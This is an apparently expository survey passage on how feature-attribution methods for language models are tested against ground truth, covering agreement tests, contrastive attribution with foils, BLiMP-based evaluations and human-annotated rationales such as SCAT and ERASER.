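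Their finding that the gradient norm does much worse applies mainly to SmoothGrad. On the transformer and the Penn Treebank, switching to the norm lowered SmoothGrad's score from 84% to 59% but slightly raised the plain gradient's, from 55% to 60%.

Small changes to the network also changed the results. Ding and Koehn trained a three-layer QRNN to imitate the original four-layer one. On Syneval, integrated gradients passed 98% of the time on the three-layer model and 80% on the original. If one layer makes this much difference, a ranking of methods on one model is weak evidence for their ranking on another. Ding and Koehn recommend testing a method on the exact model one wants to explain.

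Wrong predictions did not always lower the pass rate. For integrated gradients, it fell from 86% on correct predictions to 57% on wrong ones with the LSTM on the Penn Treebank, but rose from 79% to 94% with the transformer on Syneval. The position of the nouns matters on Syneval, where the nearest-noun rule passes in only 14% of correct predictions but 86% of wrong ones. The 79% is therefore far more impressive than the 94%, because it exceeds the rule's pass rate by 65 percentage points rather than 8.

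### Agreement tests on newer transformers

These figures are mainly of historical interest, since nobody uses these networks any more. In 2025, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* repeated the agreement test on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2. The test used about 28,800 Wikipedia sentences, each with one to four attractors between the subject and the verb. A parser identified the subject, and only the subject counted as evidence. The methods explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, so the models needed no probe. The models chose the correct form in 92% to 97% of cases, and the evaluation excluded the rest.

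The table shows the mean reciprocal rank of the subject for the smallest model of each family. ALTI-Logit, a method by Ferrando and colleagues, adds up what each layer contributes to the logit and traces the contributions of the attention layers back to the input tokens.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
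| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Gradient norm | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Gradient times input | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

A different method performed best on each model. The gradient norm was best on BERT-base, but it was barely better than chance on Llama-3.2-1B and slightly worse than chance on Llama-3.2-3B. The reason for these differences between model families is unknown. Gradient times input, which had identified the subject in most sentences on Poerner and colleagues' tiny networks, did no better than chance on GPT-2 small.

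The comparison left out SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, the two best methods in Ding and Koehn's evaluation, because a user without ground truth has no basis for choosing SmoothGrad's noise level or the baseline for integrated gradients. This is a reasonable objection to using them in practice, but leaving them out means the test cannot show whether they still work on newer models.

Even in the best results, much of the score falls outside the subject, which ranking measures alone would not show. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP had the subject among its two highest-scoring tokens in 88% of sentences, but only 39% of its positive score fell on the subject.

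The test also exposed an error in earlier ground truth. Ferrando and colleagues' benchmark had marked the first subject in each sentence, even if it belonged to a different verb. In "The man says that the pictures of the cat are", for example, this rule would mark "man" as the evidence for "are". With the corrected labels, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small was 0.81 instead of about 0.60. This difference is larger than the gap between ALTI-Logit and LRP on the same model, so a labelling mistake can matter more than the choice of method. The new labels also contain some errors, from parser mistakes and typos in Wikipedia sentences. Random errors should lower all methods' results by similar amounts, but systematic errors may affect some methods more than others.

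Treebanks make it possible to extend such tests beyond English. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) used existing treebanks to build 128,321 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences in 101 languages. The paper used these pairs to test 42 language models, not attribution methods, but its procedure identifies the subject and verb of each sentence, which an attribution test needs.

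They also had to check that each language has the agreement rule. A plural subject before the verb takes a plural verb in 99% of cases in Dutch but in only 16% in Turkish, where plural marking on the verb is optional. The English procedure would be wrong for Turkish because it would treat the plural subject as the evidence for a verb form that the subject does not require.

### Whether the subject is the only evidence

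Even in English, the subject may not be the only legitimate evidence of the verb's number. Poerner and colleagues discuss the phrase "few if any events in history", for which the network correctly predicted a plural verb. The subject is "events", but "few" also signals a plural. If the network used "few" and the attribution method correctly gave it the highest score, the method would get neither a subject hit nor a number hit, because "few" is not a noun. Ding and Koehn's test ignores "few".

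Poerner and colleagues concluded that such cases make the absolute percentages unreliable but do not invalidate comparisons between methods. This holds only if the missing evidence affects all methods equally. A method that is better at detecting the influence of "few" loses more hits than one that misses it, so the comparison can rank the worse method higher.

Current models also use nouns other than the subject. Jumelet and colleagues found that Llama3-70B and Gemma3-27B preferred the correct sentence by a smaller margin when nouns between the subject and verb differed from the subject in number, and by a larger margin when they matched it. A high score for "recovery" in the earlier example may therefore be partly right, even though "fact" is the subject.

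Attractors affect newer models too. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) observes that language models perform poorly on agreement in complex sentences that people also find difficult, and suggests that the models may rely on surface patterns instead of a general rule. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) tested transformers on phrases such as "the slogan on the posters", followed by "was" or "were". When the subject was singular, a plural attractor clearly raised the probability the models assigned to the incorrect "were". The effect was much smaller with a plural subject and a singular attractor.

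This asymmetry may arise because the models represent plural and singular differently. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) studies Pythia-70M, a small open model, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that translate a model's internal vectors into short lists of features, many of which people can interpret. After a prompt such as "the men in the park", the model normally produces a plural verb. Removing the plural features from the subject made it produce a singular verb instead. The singular features had less effect. This suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b gave similar results.

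If a model predicts singular verbs by default, agreement tests have a problem with them. In "The picture of the cat is", the model may predict "is" because the sentence has no plural noun, and no single token would then be the source of the prediction. Whether "picture" still counts as evidence depends on the comparison. Replacing it with "pictures" should change the verb, but deleting it might not. A method that measures the effect of deletion could correctly give "picture" a score near zero and fail the test. Reporting results for singular and plural verbs separately would help. In the Wikipedia sentences of the 2025 test, 67% of the verbs were plural and 33% were singular.

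Some researchers now study agreement inside the model instead of scoring input tokens. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, did this for 29 languages and five families of open models. They gave each model two prompts that asked for a verb form and differed only in the pronoun, such as "I" in one and "she" in the other. They then copied the output of one attention head from the first run into the second and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the first verb form. If $\Delta$ is the logit of that form minus the logit of the other, the measure is

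$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}{\Delta_{\text{first}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}$$

A value of 1 means this head alone restores the whole preference, and 0 means it has no effect. Since the prompts differ only in the pronoun, the pronoun must be the source of any change in the verb form, and no parser is needed to identify it. Many of the same heads mattered across languages that mark agreement on the verb. However, Gidi and colleagues kept only prompts that the models answered correctly, and none of the prompts had an attractor, such as "cat" in "The pictures of the cat". Their results therefore show how the models use the subject in the easier case, when nothing competes with it.

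## Minimal pairs and the question of why one word and not another

Ding and Koehn's probe separated a verb's number from the choice of verb, but the resulting scores did not explain the model's own output. Contrastive attribution leaves the model unchanged and explains why it preferred one word over another, such as "are" over "is", instead of explaining a single prediction.

Yin and Neubig illustrate the need to ask why a model predicts one word and not another with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Several words contribute to this prediction: "from" requires a verb ending in "-ing", "dog" suggests what kind of noise to expect, and "stop" suggests that the activity is unwelcome. Plain gradient times input combines all this evidence in one list of scores, and it usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from".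 That score is defensible, since "from" rules out "bark", "barked" and most of the vocabulary. But "from" fits "crying" and "walking" just as well, so it does not explain why the model predicted "barking" instead.

A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative makes only one distinction, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and each choice involves grammar, topic and meaning at once. Contrastive attribution isolates one of these distinctions by comparing the predicted token with a chosen alternative, called the foil. When Yin and Neubig examined the prediction "barking", the input word "dog" stood out as the reason when the foil was "crying", and "stop" stood out when the foil was "walking".

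### Subtracting the foil

The quantity to explain is the logit of the target minus the logit of the foil:

$$d(x) = \ell_{\text{target}}(x) - \ell_{\text{foil}}(x) = \ln \frac{p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{foil}}}$$

The two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels, so the rest of the vocabulary no longer matters. Yin and Neubig put $d$ in place of the target's logit in three existing methods. The contrastive gradient norm is

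$$\phi_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{target}}}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{foil}}}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert$$

Contrastive gradient times input is

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \left( \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{target}}}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{foil}}}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

and contrastive erasure is

$$\phi_i = \big[\ell_{\text{target}}(x) - \ell_{\text{target}}(x_{\text{without } i})\big] - \big[\ell_{\text{foil}}(x) - \ell_{\text{foil}}(x_{\text{without } i})\big]$$

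For gradient times input and erasure, the contrastive score is simply the token's score for the target minus its score for the foil. The following invented scores show the effect:

| Token | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| dog | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| from | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

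"From" has the highest plain score, but it supports all three verbs equally, so its contrastive score is 0 in both contrasts. This does not mean that the model ignored it. Subtracting plain scores does not work for the gradient norm, because the contrastive version subtracts one gradient from the other before taking the length. Two gradients of equal length can point in different directions, in which case their difference has a length above 0.

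The difference of 2.5 for "dog" also doesn't show whether "dog" favours "barking" or counts against "crying". To distinguish these cases, *NormXLogit* (2024) computes separate scores for the target and the foil.

The same subtraction works for translation. Yin and Neubig had a model translate "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today" into French, where "it" becomes the masculine "il". The plain scores highlighted the English word "vase". With the feminine "elle" as the foil, the French words "nouveau vase" also received high scores, because they show the gender and the English sentence does not.

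Contrast does not have to involve gradients or erasure. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, read off the model's next-word probabilities after every token of the prompt. Their forward score is the change in the target's lead over the foil when token $i$ arrives:

$$\phi_i = r_i - r_{i-1}, \qquad r_i = p_i(\text{target}) - p_i(\text{foil})$$

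This takes a single run of the model, but it can credit the wrong word. After "The pictures of the", neither "are" nor "is" is a likely next word, so the lead is close to 0. The lead jumps when "cat" makes a verb possible, so "cat" gets the credit even though "pictures" determines the verb's number. A backward version avoids this by starting with the last token alone and adding the earlier ones, so the lead should jump when "pictures" is added. Feng and colleagues also propose summing the two scores.

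### How a minimal pair supplies the foil and the evidence

Minimal pairs provide both the foil that a contrast needs and the evidence tokens needed to test the scores. BLiMP, a benchmark of English grammar, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". The shared beginning becomes the prompt, "themselves" becomes the target, and "herself" becomes the foil. The second sentence is wrong only because "herself" does not match "teenagers" in number, so "teenagers" is the evidence.

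Yin and Neubig selected five grammatical phenomena from BLiMP and wrote a rule for each that extracts the evidence automatically, using a parser and a program that finds words referring to the same person or thing. They report using 12 BLiMP sets, called paradigms, but their tables list 11.

| Phenomenon (paradigms) | Prompt | Target / foil | Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun agreement (2) | Katherine can't help | herself / himself | Words that refer to the same person or thing as the pronoun | Katherine |
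| Argument structure (1) | Amanda was respected by some | waitresses / picture | Main verb | respected |
| Determiner–noun agreement (4) | Phillip was lifting this | mouse / mice | Determiner of the noun | this |
| Negative polarity (1) | Even these trucks have | often / ever | The word "even" | Even |
| Subject–verb agreement (3) | A sketch of lights | doesn't / don't | Subject of the verb | sketch |

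Two of the rules are doubtful. "Ever" usually needs a negation, as in "These trucks haven't ever slowed". It is unacceptable in the example because "not" is missing, and no method can score a missing word. "Even" occurs in both sentences of the pair, and deleting it would not make "ever" acceptable, so a method that gives "even" a low score may be right.

The argument structure example has a different flaw. There are two reasons to reject its foil, "picture", because "respected by" calls for a person and "some" normally goes with a plural. Feng and colleagues separate these reasons by changing the foil. They attribute the choice of "waitresses" over "waitress" to "some", and the choice of "waitress" over "pictures" to "respected". With BLiMP's foil, a model could reject "picture" because of "some", and a faithful method would then fail the test.

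### How much contrast improves the match

Yin and Neubig tested the plain and contrastive versions on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), averaged over the 11 paradigms. Random scores reach 0.57 on both models because the prompts are short.

| Method | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
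| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Contrast improved every average, but the plain methods had been hardly better than chance. Contrastive gradient times input on GPT-Neo was still no better than chance, and contrast lowered its MRR in eight of the 11 paradigms. Only erasure on GPT-Neo gained more than 0.10.

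The gain depended on how far the evidence was from the predicted word. On GPT-2, contrast made both gradient methods worse in the four paradigms where the evidence is usually the token just before the prediction, but improved both in the other seven, where the average distance is two to four tokens. Yin and Neubig conclude that contrastive explanations are better at capturing decisions that need longer-range context.

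Another explanation is that the plain method tends to choose the last token, which helps when that token is the correct one. For prompts such as "Phillip was lifting this", which end in the determiner, plain gradient times input had an MRR of 0.98 on GPT-2, against 0.51 for the contrastive version. On the paradigm that puts an adjective after the determiner, as in "Tracy praises those lucky", the plain method fell to 0.35, below the 0.41 of random scores, while the contrastive version scored 0.48. The 0.98 therefore probably reflects position and is weak evidence that the method detects determiners. If so, part of the growth with distance comes from the plain method losing its positional advantage. The distances are also too short to show much about long-range context.

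Yin and Neubig also tested whether the scores help people predict the model's behavior. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a prompt and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had given the higher probability. The 20 word pairs included "herself" and "himself" from BLiMP and pairs that the model often confuses, such as "wine" and "grape". Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten pairs, for a total of 4,000 judgements. GPT-2 was right in half of the sentences, so always choosing the correct word would have done no better than chance.

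| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Contrast raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when a developer most needs an explanation, the students guessed at close to chance whatever they saw. How useful people find an explanation is also a poor guide to how much it helps them. The students found contrastive erasure useful 18 percentage points more often than plain erasure, although it improved their guesses very little.

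### Tracing the logit difference back to the input

Ferrando and colleagues adopted the BLiMP rules to test two methods of their own, Logit and ALTI-Logit. Both methods work because a transformer builds its final vector $h$ by addition. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, and each block adds its output to a running total. The logit is the product of $h$ and $w_t$, so it is also a sum, with one term for each block.

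The attention block's output is itself a sum of one vector $T_{l,j}$ for each position $j$ it reads from in layer $l$. The contribution of that position to the preference for the target is

$$c_{l,j} = T_{l,j} \cdot (w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{foil}})$$

The Logit method adds up these contributions over the layers and credits them to the word at position $j$. After a few layers, however, that position also holds information from other words. ALTI-Logit corrects for this by estimating the share $m_{l,j,i}$ of input token $i$ in the vector at position $j$ as it enters layer $l$:

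$$\phi_i = \sum_l \sum_j m_{l,j,i}\, c_{l,j}$$

In an example from the paper, the model predicts "time", and two positions contribute 10 and 4 to its logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so its attribution is $10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$.

To keep the sums simple, the method treats the attention weights as fixed numbers, although they also depend on the input words. It also does not trace the feed-forward blocks' contributions back to any word. In GPT-2 Small, Ferrando and colleagues found a feed-forward unit that favours singular nouns after "this" or "that" and another that favours plural nouns after "these" or "those". A determiner's score therefore leaves out the part of its influence that reaches the logit through such units.

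They kept nine of the 11 BLiMP paradigms and added two kinds of longer text. One is four sets of natural sentences from Linzen and colleagues' corpus, with nouns of the opposite number as attractors. The other tests indirect objects. Given "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", the model should predict "Evelyn", and the evidence is the earlier "Evelyn". The table gives the MRR on GPT-2 Small for a selection of the datasets. All the methods are contrastive, and the distance is the average number of tokens between the evidence and the prediction.

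| Dataset | Distance | ALTI-Logit | Logit | Erasure | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender | 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Determiner–noun | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Determiner–noun with adjective | 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Argument structure | 3.3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
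| Negative polarity | 3.2 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Subject–verb with attractor | 3.9 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Natural sentences, longest distance | 16.4 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Indirect object | 14.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Ferrando and colleagues conclude that their two methods consistently match the evidence better than the alternatives, but the gradient norm did best on argument structure and negative polarity, the two phenomena with doubtful rules. ALTI-Logit scored below chance on negative polarity, which could mean that the method failed or that it correctly did not attribute the prediction to "even".

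ALTI-Logit's correction for mixed information helped when the evidence was far away but hurt when it was close. It beat plain Logit on all four sets of natural sentences but did worse on determiners. The labelling error described earlier also affects the results for the natural sentences.

The perfect scores on indirect objects are less impressive than they look. The labeled evidence is an earlier copy of the target, so a rule that searches the prompt for the predicted word would also score 1.00, without using the model. The ground truth also omits the second "Lee", which is arguably evidence because it shows that Lee is the giver and so rules out the foil.

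### Sentences with more than one clue

In the two paradigms that Ferrando and colleagues dropped, many sentences resemble "Many people have", where "many" also shows the plural but the rule marks only the noun. If the model relied on "many", a faithful method would rank "many" first and "people" second, giving the noun a reciprocal rank of 0.5. With only two tokens before the verb, random scores average 0.75, so the faithful method would look worse than guessing. In Yin and Neubig's results for GPT-2, random scores reached 0.76 and 0.85 on these paradigms.

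Dropping those paradigms did not remove the problem completely. Ferrando and colleagues kept a paradigm that includes the sentence "Many teenagers were helping themselves". Here "were" also signals a plural, but a rule that marks only words referring to the teenagers would leave it out.

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, made a stronger assumption, namely that one cue word alone determines the correct answer in each BLiMP pair. They used five paradigms, including one of the two that Ferrando and colleagues dropped. Their method, Value Zeroing, measures how much each word contributes to the vector at the predicted position. In an attention block, every token supplies a value vector, which carries its information, while two other vectors help determine the attention weights. Value Zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero, leaves the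 weights unchanged and measures how far the output vector turns:

$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i,\ \tilde{x}_i^{\text{without } j}\big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the layer's output at position $i$. The score measures a change in the vector rather than in the preference between two words, so it has no foil.

The models were BERT and two similar ones, which fill a gap in a sentence and can use words on both sides of it. In "Jeffrey has not passed ___ museums", the target is "these", the foil is "this", and the cue, "museums", comes after the gap. Value Zeroing gave the cue words more weight than the other measures of information mixing did. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores.

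An example from Mohebbi and colleagues shows how to tell whether the model or the attribution method is responsible for a mismatch. A version of BERT had to choose between "were" and "is" in a sentence with the subject "pictures" and the attractor "hat". The gradient methods highlighted "hat". But when Mohebbi and colleagues replaced "pictures" with an unknown-word token, the probability of "were" relative to "is" fell by 0.99. BERT clearly depended on "pictures", so the gradient methods were wrong. Over the whole test set, Value Zeroing scores for the original BERT had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the effects of such replacements, the highest of any method compared. A method that matches the cue words can therefore still miss much of what affects the prediction.

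Mohebbi and colleagues gave the BERT in this example extra training on choosing between targets and foils, to make sure that it used the cue words. *NormXLogit* trains its test model in a similar way. This makes the ground truth more reliable, but the results then apply to a model that was trained on the task used to test it.

Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, studied texts in which any one of several cue words is enough to predict the right answer. They used Wikipedia biographies, such as one that introduces Ron Masak as an American actor, continues with "He" and then mentions "his work" in the theatre. The models had to predict the last pronoun, here "his". The first name, "actor" and "He" each reveal the gender. The test set had 287 biographies for each number of cues from two to six.

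To measure each cue's effect, the researchers wrote a second version of every text with all the genders swapped. They then copied one word's value vector from the run on the swapped text into the run on the original and recorded how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell. BERT depended most on the first cue. GPT-2 depended more on the later ones, except in texts with only two cues, where the second cue was a surname and so did not indicate gender.

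If the first name is the only token marked as evidence, a faithful method would pass on BERT but often fail on GPT-2, even if both models predicted the right pronoun for a legitimate reason. Marking every mention of the person avoids these unfair failures. But MRR then gives full credit for any one mention, so a method could pass by highlighting one that the model hardly used.

### Artificial sentences and the choice of foil

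BLiMP's sentences are short and follow templates, which makes them easy to parse but unlike most text that models process. Yin and Neubig acknowledge that extraction rules that work on these sentences may fail on other text. Ferrando and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for a broader range of sentences. Natural sentences make the test more realistic but cause more parser errors.

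In one measure, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* counted a token in its Wikipedia sentences as correct if it was part of the subject and had a positive score, or was outside the subject and had a score of zero or below. ALTI-Logit, LRP and AttnLRP got only 23% to 45% of tokens right, while random signs got about 50%. Many words outside the subject therefore still had positive scores after the foil was subtracted, even though the target and foil differed only in number. Some of these scores may be noise, and others may reflect real influence from words that the grammar rule ignores.

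Each BLiMP pair includes a wrong word to use as the foil, but ordinary text does not. A user who wants to know why a model wrote "barking" could choose any of thousands of other words as the foil and get different attribution scores for each. Tan and colleagues' analysis of failures on long prompts, which a later section covers, also depends on which alternative token they choose.

Grouping foils that lead to similar explanations can make the choice of foil less arbitrary. Yin and Neubig compared each of a set of frequent target words with 10,000 foils in 500 sentences, then grouped the foils with similar scores. For the target "page", one group consisted mostly of plurals such as "tabs", "icons" and "boxes". For "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself". A user could compare the target with a whole group, so that the result depends less on any single foil.

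Sometimes no suitable foil exists. Jumelet and colleagues note that Arabic verbs do not take plural endings when they come before the subject, so in this word order there is no incorrect singular to compare with a correct plural. Gidi and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the subject instead of the verb. The verb's logit can change even if its form is the same after both subjects, and they measure how much of that change each attention head accounts for.

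*Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on finding the internal components responsible for a behaviour, also uses pairs with different subjects. It contrasts "These students who loved the Borgias" with "This student who loved the Borgias", changing the determiner along with the noun. Both words show the subject's number, so an attribution test built on these pairs would need to mark both as evidence. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) keeps the usual BLiMP pairs but looks for the source of the model's preference in the training data. It estimates how much individual training examples contributed to the difference in log-probability between the two sentences.

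Contrast matters less when a model has few answers to choose from. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) compared plain and contrastive scores for text classifiers. With only two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other, and on film reviews plain and contrastive LRP scores selected almost exactly the same words (kappa of 0.99). On biographies of people in five medical occupations, both kinds of scores agreed about equally well with the words that human annotators had marked.

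The annotators did respond to the contrast. They marked eight words on average when Eberle and colleagues asked why a biography described, for example, a surgeon, and four when asked why it described a surgeon rather than a physician. In one surgeon's biography, they no longer marked "medical degree", which a physician would also have.

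## Asking people which words decided the answer

Grammar covers only a small part of what language models predict. No grammatical rule identifies the words that make a film review positive or show that a claim about the climate is false, so researchers ask people to highlight them. The highlighted words are called a rationale.

Anyone who builds a dataset of rationales has to decide who highlights the words, how much text annotators see, how much of it they should mark and what to do when they disagree. These decisions determine which words count as evidence and can change which attribution method scores highest.

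### Twenty translators and a French pronoun

Yin and colleagues compared a model's attention with people's judgements about French pronouns from SCAT (Supporting Context for Ambiguous Translations), a dataset they built from subtitles. In one example, a speaker asks "Have we got her report?" and hears "Yes, it's in the infirmary already". The translation of "it" should be "il" rather than "elle" because "rapport", the French word for "report", is masculine, but a translator can't tell this from the reply alone.

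Yin and colleagues hired 20 freelance translators, all native speakers of English or French. For each example, a translator saw the English sentence and two French versions with different pronouns, chose one, highlighted the words that had helped and rated their own confidence. If several words were each enough to decide, the translator was to mark only the most salient. The amount of preceding text varied between examples:

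| Preceding sentences shown | Correct pronoun | "Not at all" confident |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 27.0% |
| One in English | 90.6% | 13.2% |
| One in French | 93.0% | 9.2% |
| One in each language | 93.6% | 6.7% |
| Five in each language | 95.9% | 2.8% |

Seeing the noun mattered more than the number of sentences. Translators were right in 96.0% of cases when the text included the noun and in 75.4% when it did not. They tended to choose the masculine pronoun and often agreed on wrong answers with high confidence. People can therefore be right for the wrong reasons too, and the words they highlight to justify a default choice may have had little influence on it.

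To check quality, a control group of eight colleagues who spoke both languages annotated 100 examples that every translator also received. Yin and colleagues discarded the work of translators who made several mistakes where the control group had been right, or who highlighted words of little relevance that nobody in the control group had marked. This removes careless work, but it also biases the dataset towards the control group's idea of relevance.

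On the shared examples, the translators agreed on 91.0% of the answers, but the average F1 between their highlighted words was only 0.52. The instruction to mark only the most salient words probably contributed to this low overlap. In "son rapport" ("her report"), both "son" and "rapport" show that the noun is masculine. If one translator marks "son" and another marks "rapport", their F1 is 0 even though both choices are reasonable.

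Yin and colleagues report 14,000 annotated pronoun examples, although 20 translators with 400 examples each would account for only 8,000. When the translators highlighted the noun that the pronoun refers to, they highlighted it in the French text three quarters of the time, since French shows the gender and English usually does not. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the translators might have looked at the English more if they had been translating from scratch rather than choosing between two versions.

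### Training a model to attend to the marked words

The translation model in this study was a transformer with two parts. Its encoder reads the English text, and its decoder writes the French, attending both to the encoder's output (cross-attention) and to the French text so far (self-attention). Yin and colleagues measured how much attention went from the ambiguous pronoun to the words the translators had marked. They then trained the model to increase this attention by adding a penalty to its usual training objective:

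$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, a)$$

Here $q$ is spread evenly over the marked words, $a$ is the model's attention and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training used 11,471 SCAT examples. One version learned translation and attention together from the start, while another learned to translate first. The table compares the original model with this second version, using the best layer and head for each figure.

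| Attention | Share on marked words, original | Share on marked words, trained | Probes needed, original | Probes needed, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.61 | 0.53 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Decoder, to the English | 0.13 | 0.63 | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| Decoder, to the French | 0.10 | 0.31 | 13.5 | 10.0 |
| Equal weights | 0.04 | 0.04 | 12.6 | 12.6 |

The original model matched the translators best in the encoder, which reads only English, even though the translators had relied mainly on French. Training made the decoder match the translators considerably better. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which attention the training targeted in this version, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was a side effect.

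Training also improved the translation of ambiguous pronouns. Their F-measure against reference translations rose from 0.36 to 0.42 in the version trained on both tasks from the start and to 0.48 in the other version. The score for other words stayed at 0.44. Training did not help the model choose between the meanings of ambiguous words such as "charm".

To test whether the models used the marked words, Yin and colleagues hid parts of the context and measured how often each model preferred the correct pronoun to the wrong one:

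| Hidden from the model | Original | Trained on both from the start | Translation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.5% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| Marked words | 75.1% | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| Random words (10% of the context) | 76.0% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| All context | 65.3% | 67.1% | 68.7% |

For the original model, hiding the marked words did about as much damage as hiding random ones. The random selection may have contained more words, so each marked word could still have mattered more than average. Even so, SCAT is a doubtful ground truth for this model, because a faithful attribution method would often have to point to words the translators ignored. For the model that learned translation first, SCAT is a much better one. Without the marked words, that model was right only 55.0% of the time, close to guessing. Oddly, it did better with no context at all, perhaps because the words that remained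 were misleading. (A later section covers SCAT+, an extended version of the dataset, and PECoRe, a method for finding the context that a translation depends on.)

### Marking enough evidence or all of it

SCAT's translators marked the most salient words, but in many datasets annotators mark either enough words to justify the answer or all the relevant ones. DeYoung and colleagues call these sufficient and comprehensive rationales. A review that calls a film "brilliant", "moving" and "superbly acted" has three sufficient rationales of one or two words each. If the annotator stops after "brilliant", a method that highlights "moving" loses precision without having made a mistake.

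The seven datasets in *ERASER* differ widely in length and in how much of the text annotators marked. The table gives the share marked in the training data.

| Dataset | What the annotators justified | Average tokens | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | The effect of a treatment in a medical trial | 4,761 | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | A yes or no answer from Wikipedia | 3,583 | 6.6% |
| Movie Reviews | A positive or negative opinion | 774 | 9.4% |
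| FEVER | Support for a claim, or its refutation | 327 | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | An answer that draws on several sentences | 303 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | An answer to a commonsense question | 28 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | The relation between two sentences | 16 | 27.3% |

DeYoung and colleagues collected new, comprehensive rationales for parts of the first three datasets. The share of text marked rose to 19% in a sample of film reviews and to about 4.5% in the medical articles, so the original annotators had left out much of the evidence.

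Most of the datasets also mark whole sentences or passages, while attribution methods score individual tokens. The average marked passage in BoolQ has 110 tokens. A method that selects the three decisive words in such a passage has perfect precision but a recall below 3%.

Four medical professionals annotated the medical articles, spending an average of 31 minutes on each, after passing a trial on three documents. Because these annotators were experts, DeYoung and colleagues assigned only one to each article, so it is unknown how well they would have agreed. For BoolQ, DeYoung and colleagues used anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who each had more than 10,000 accepted tasks. They paid these workers $1.50 per document, which took 21 minutes on average, and describe this rate as unintentionally low.

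In e-SNLI, the words annotators could highlight depended on the label. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the label records whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). For neutral pairs, annotators could highlight words only in the hypothesis. Suppose the premise is "A man plays guitar on a stage" and the hypothesis is "A man plays guitar for his family". Annotators could highlight "for his family" but not "stage", even though judging the pair neutral requires reading the premise. Because of this rule, a method that gives "stage" a high score counts as wrong.

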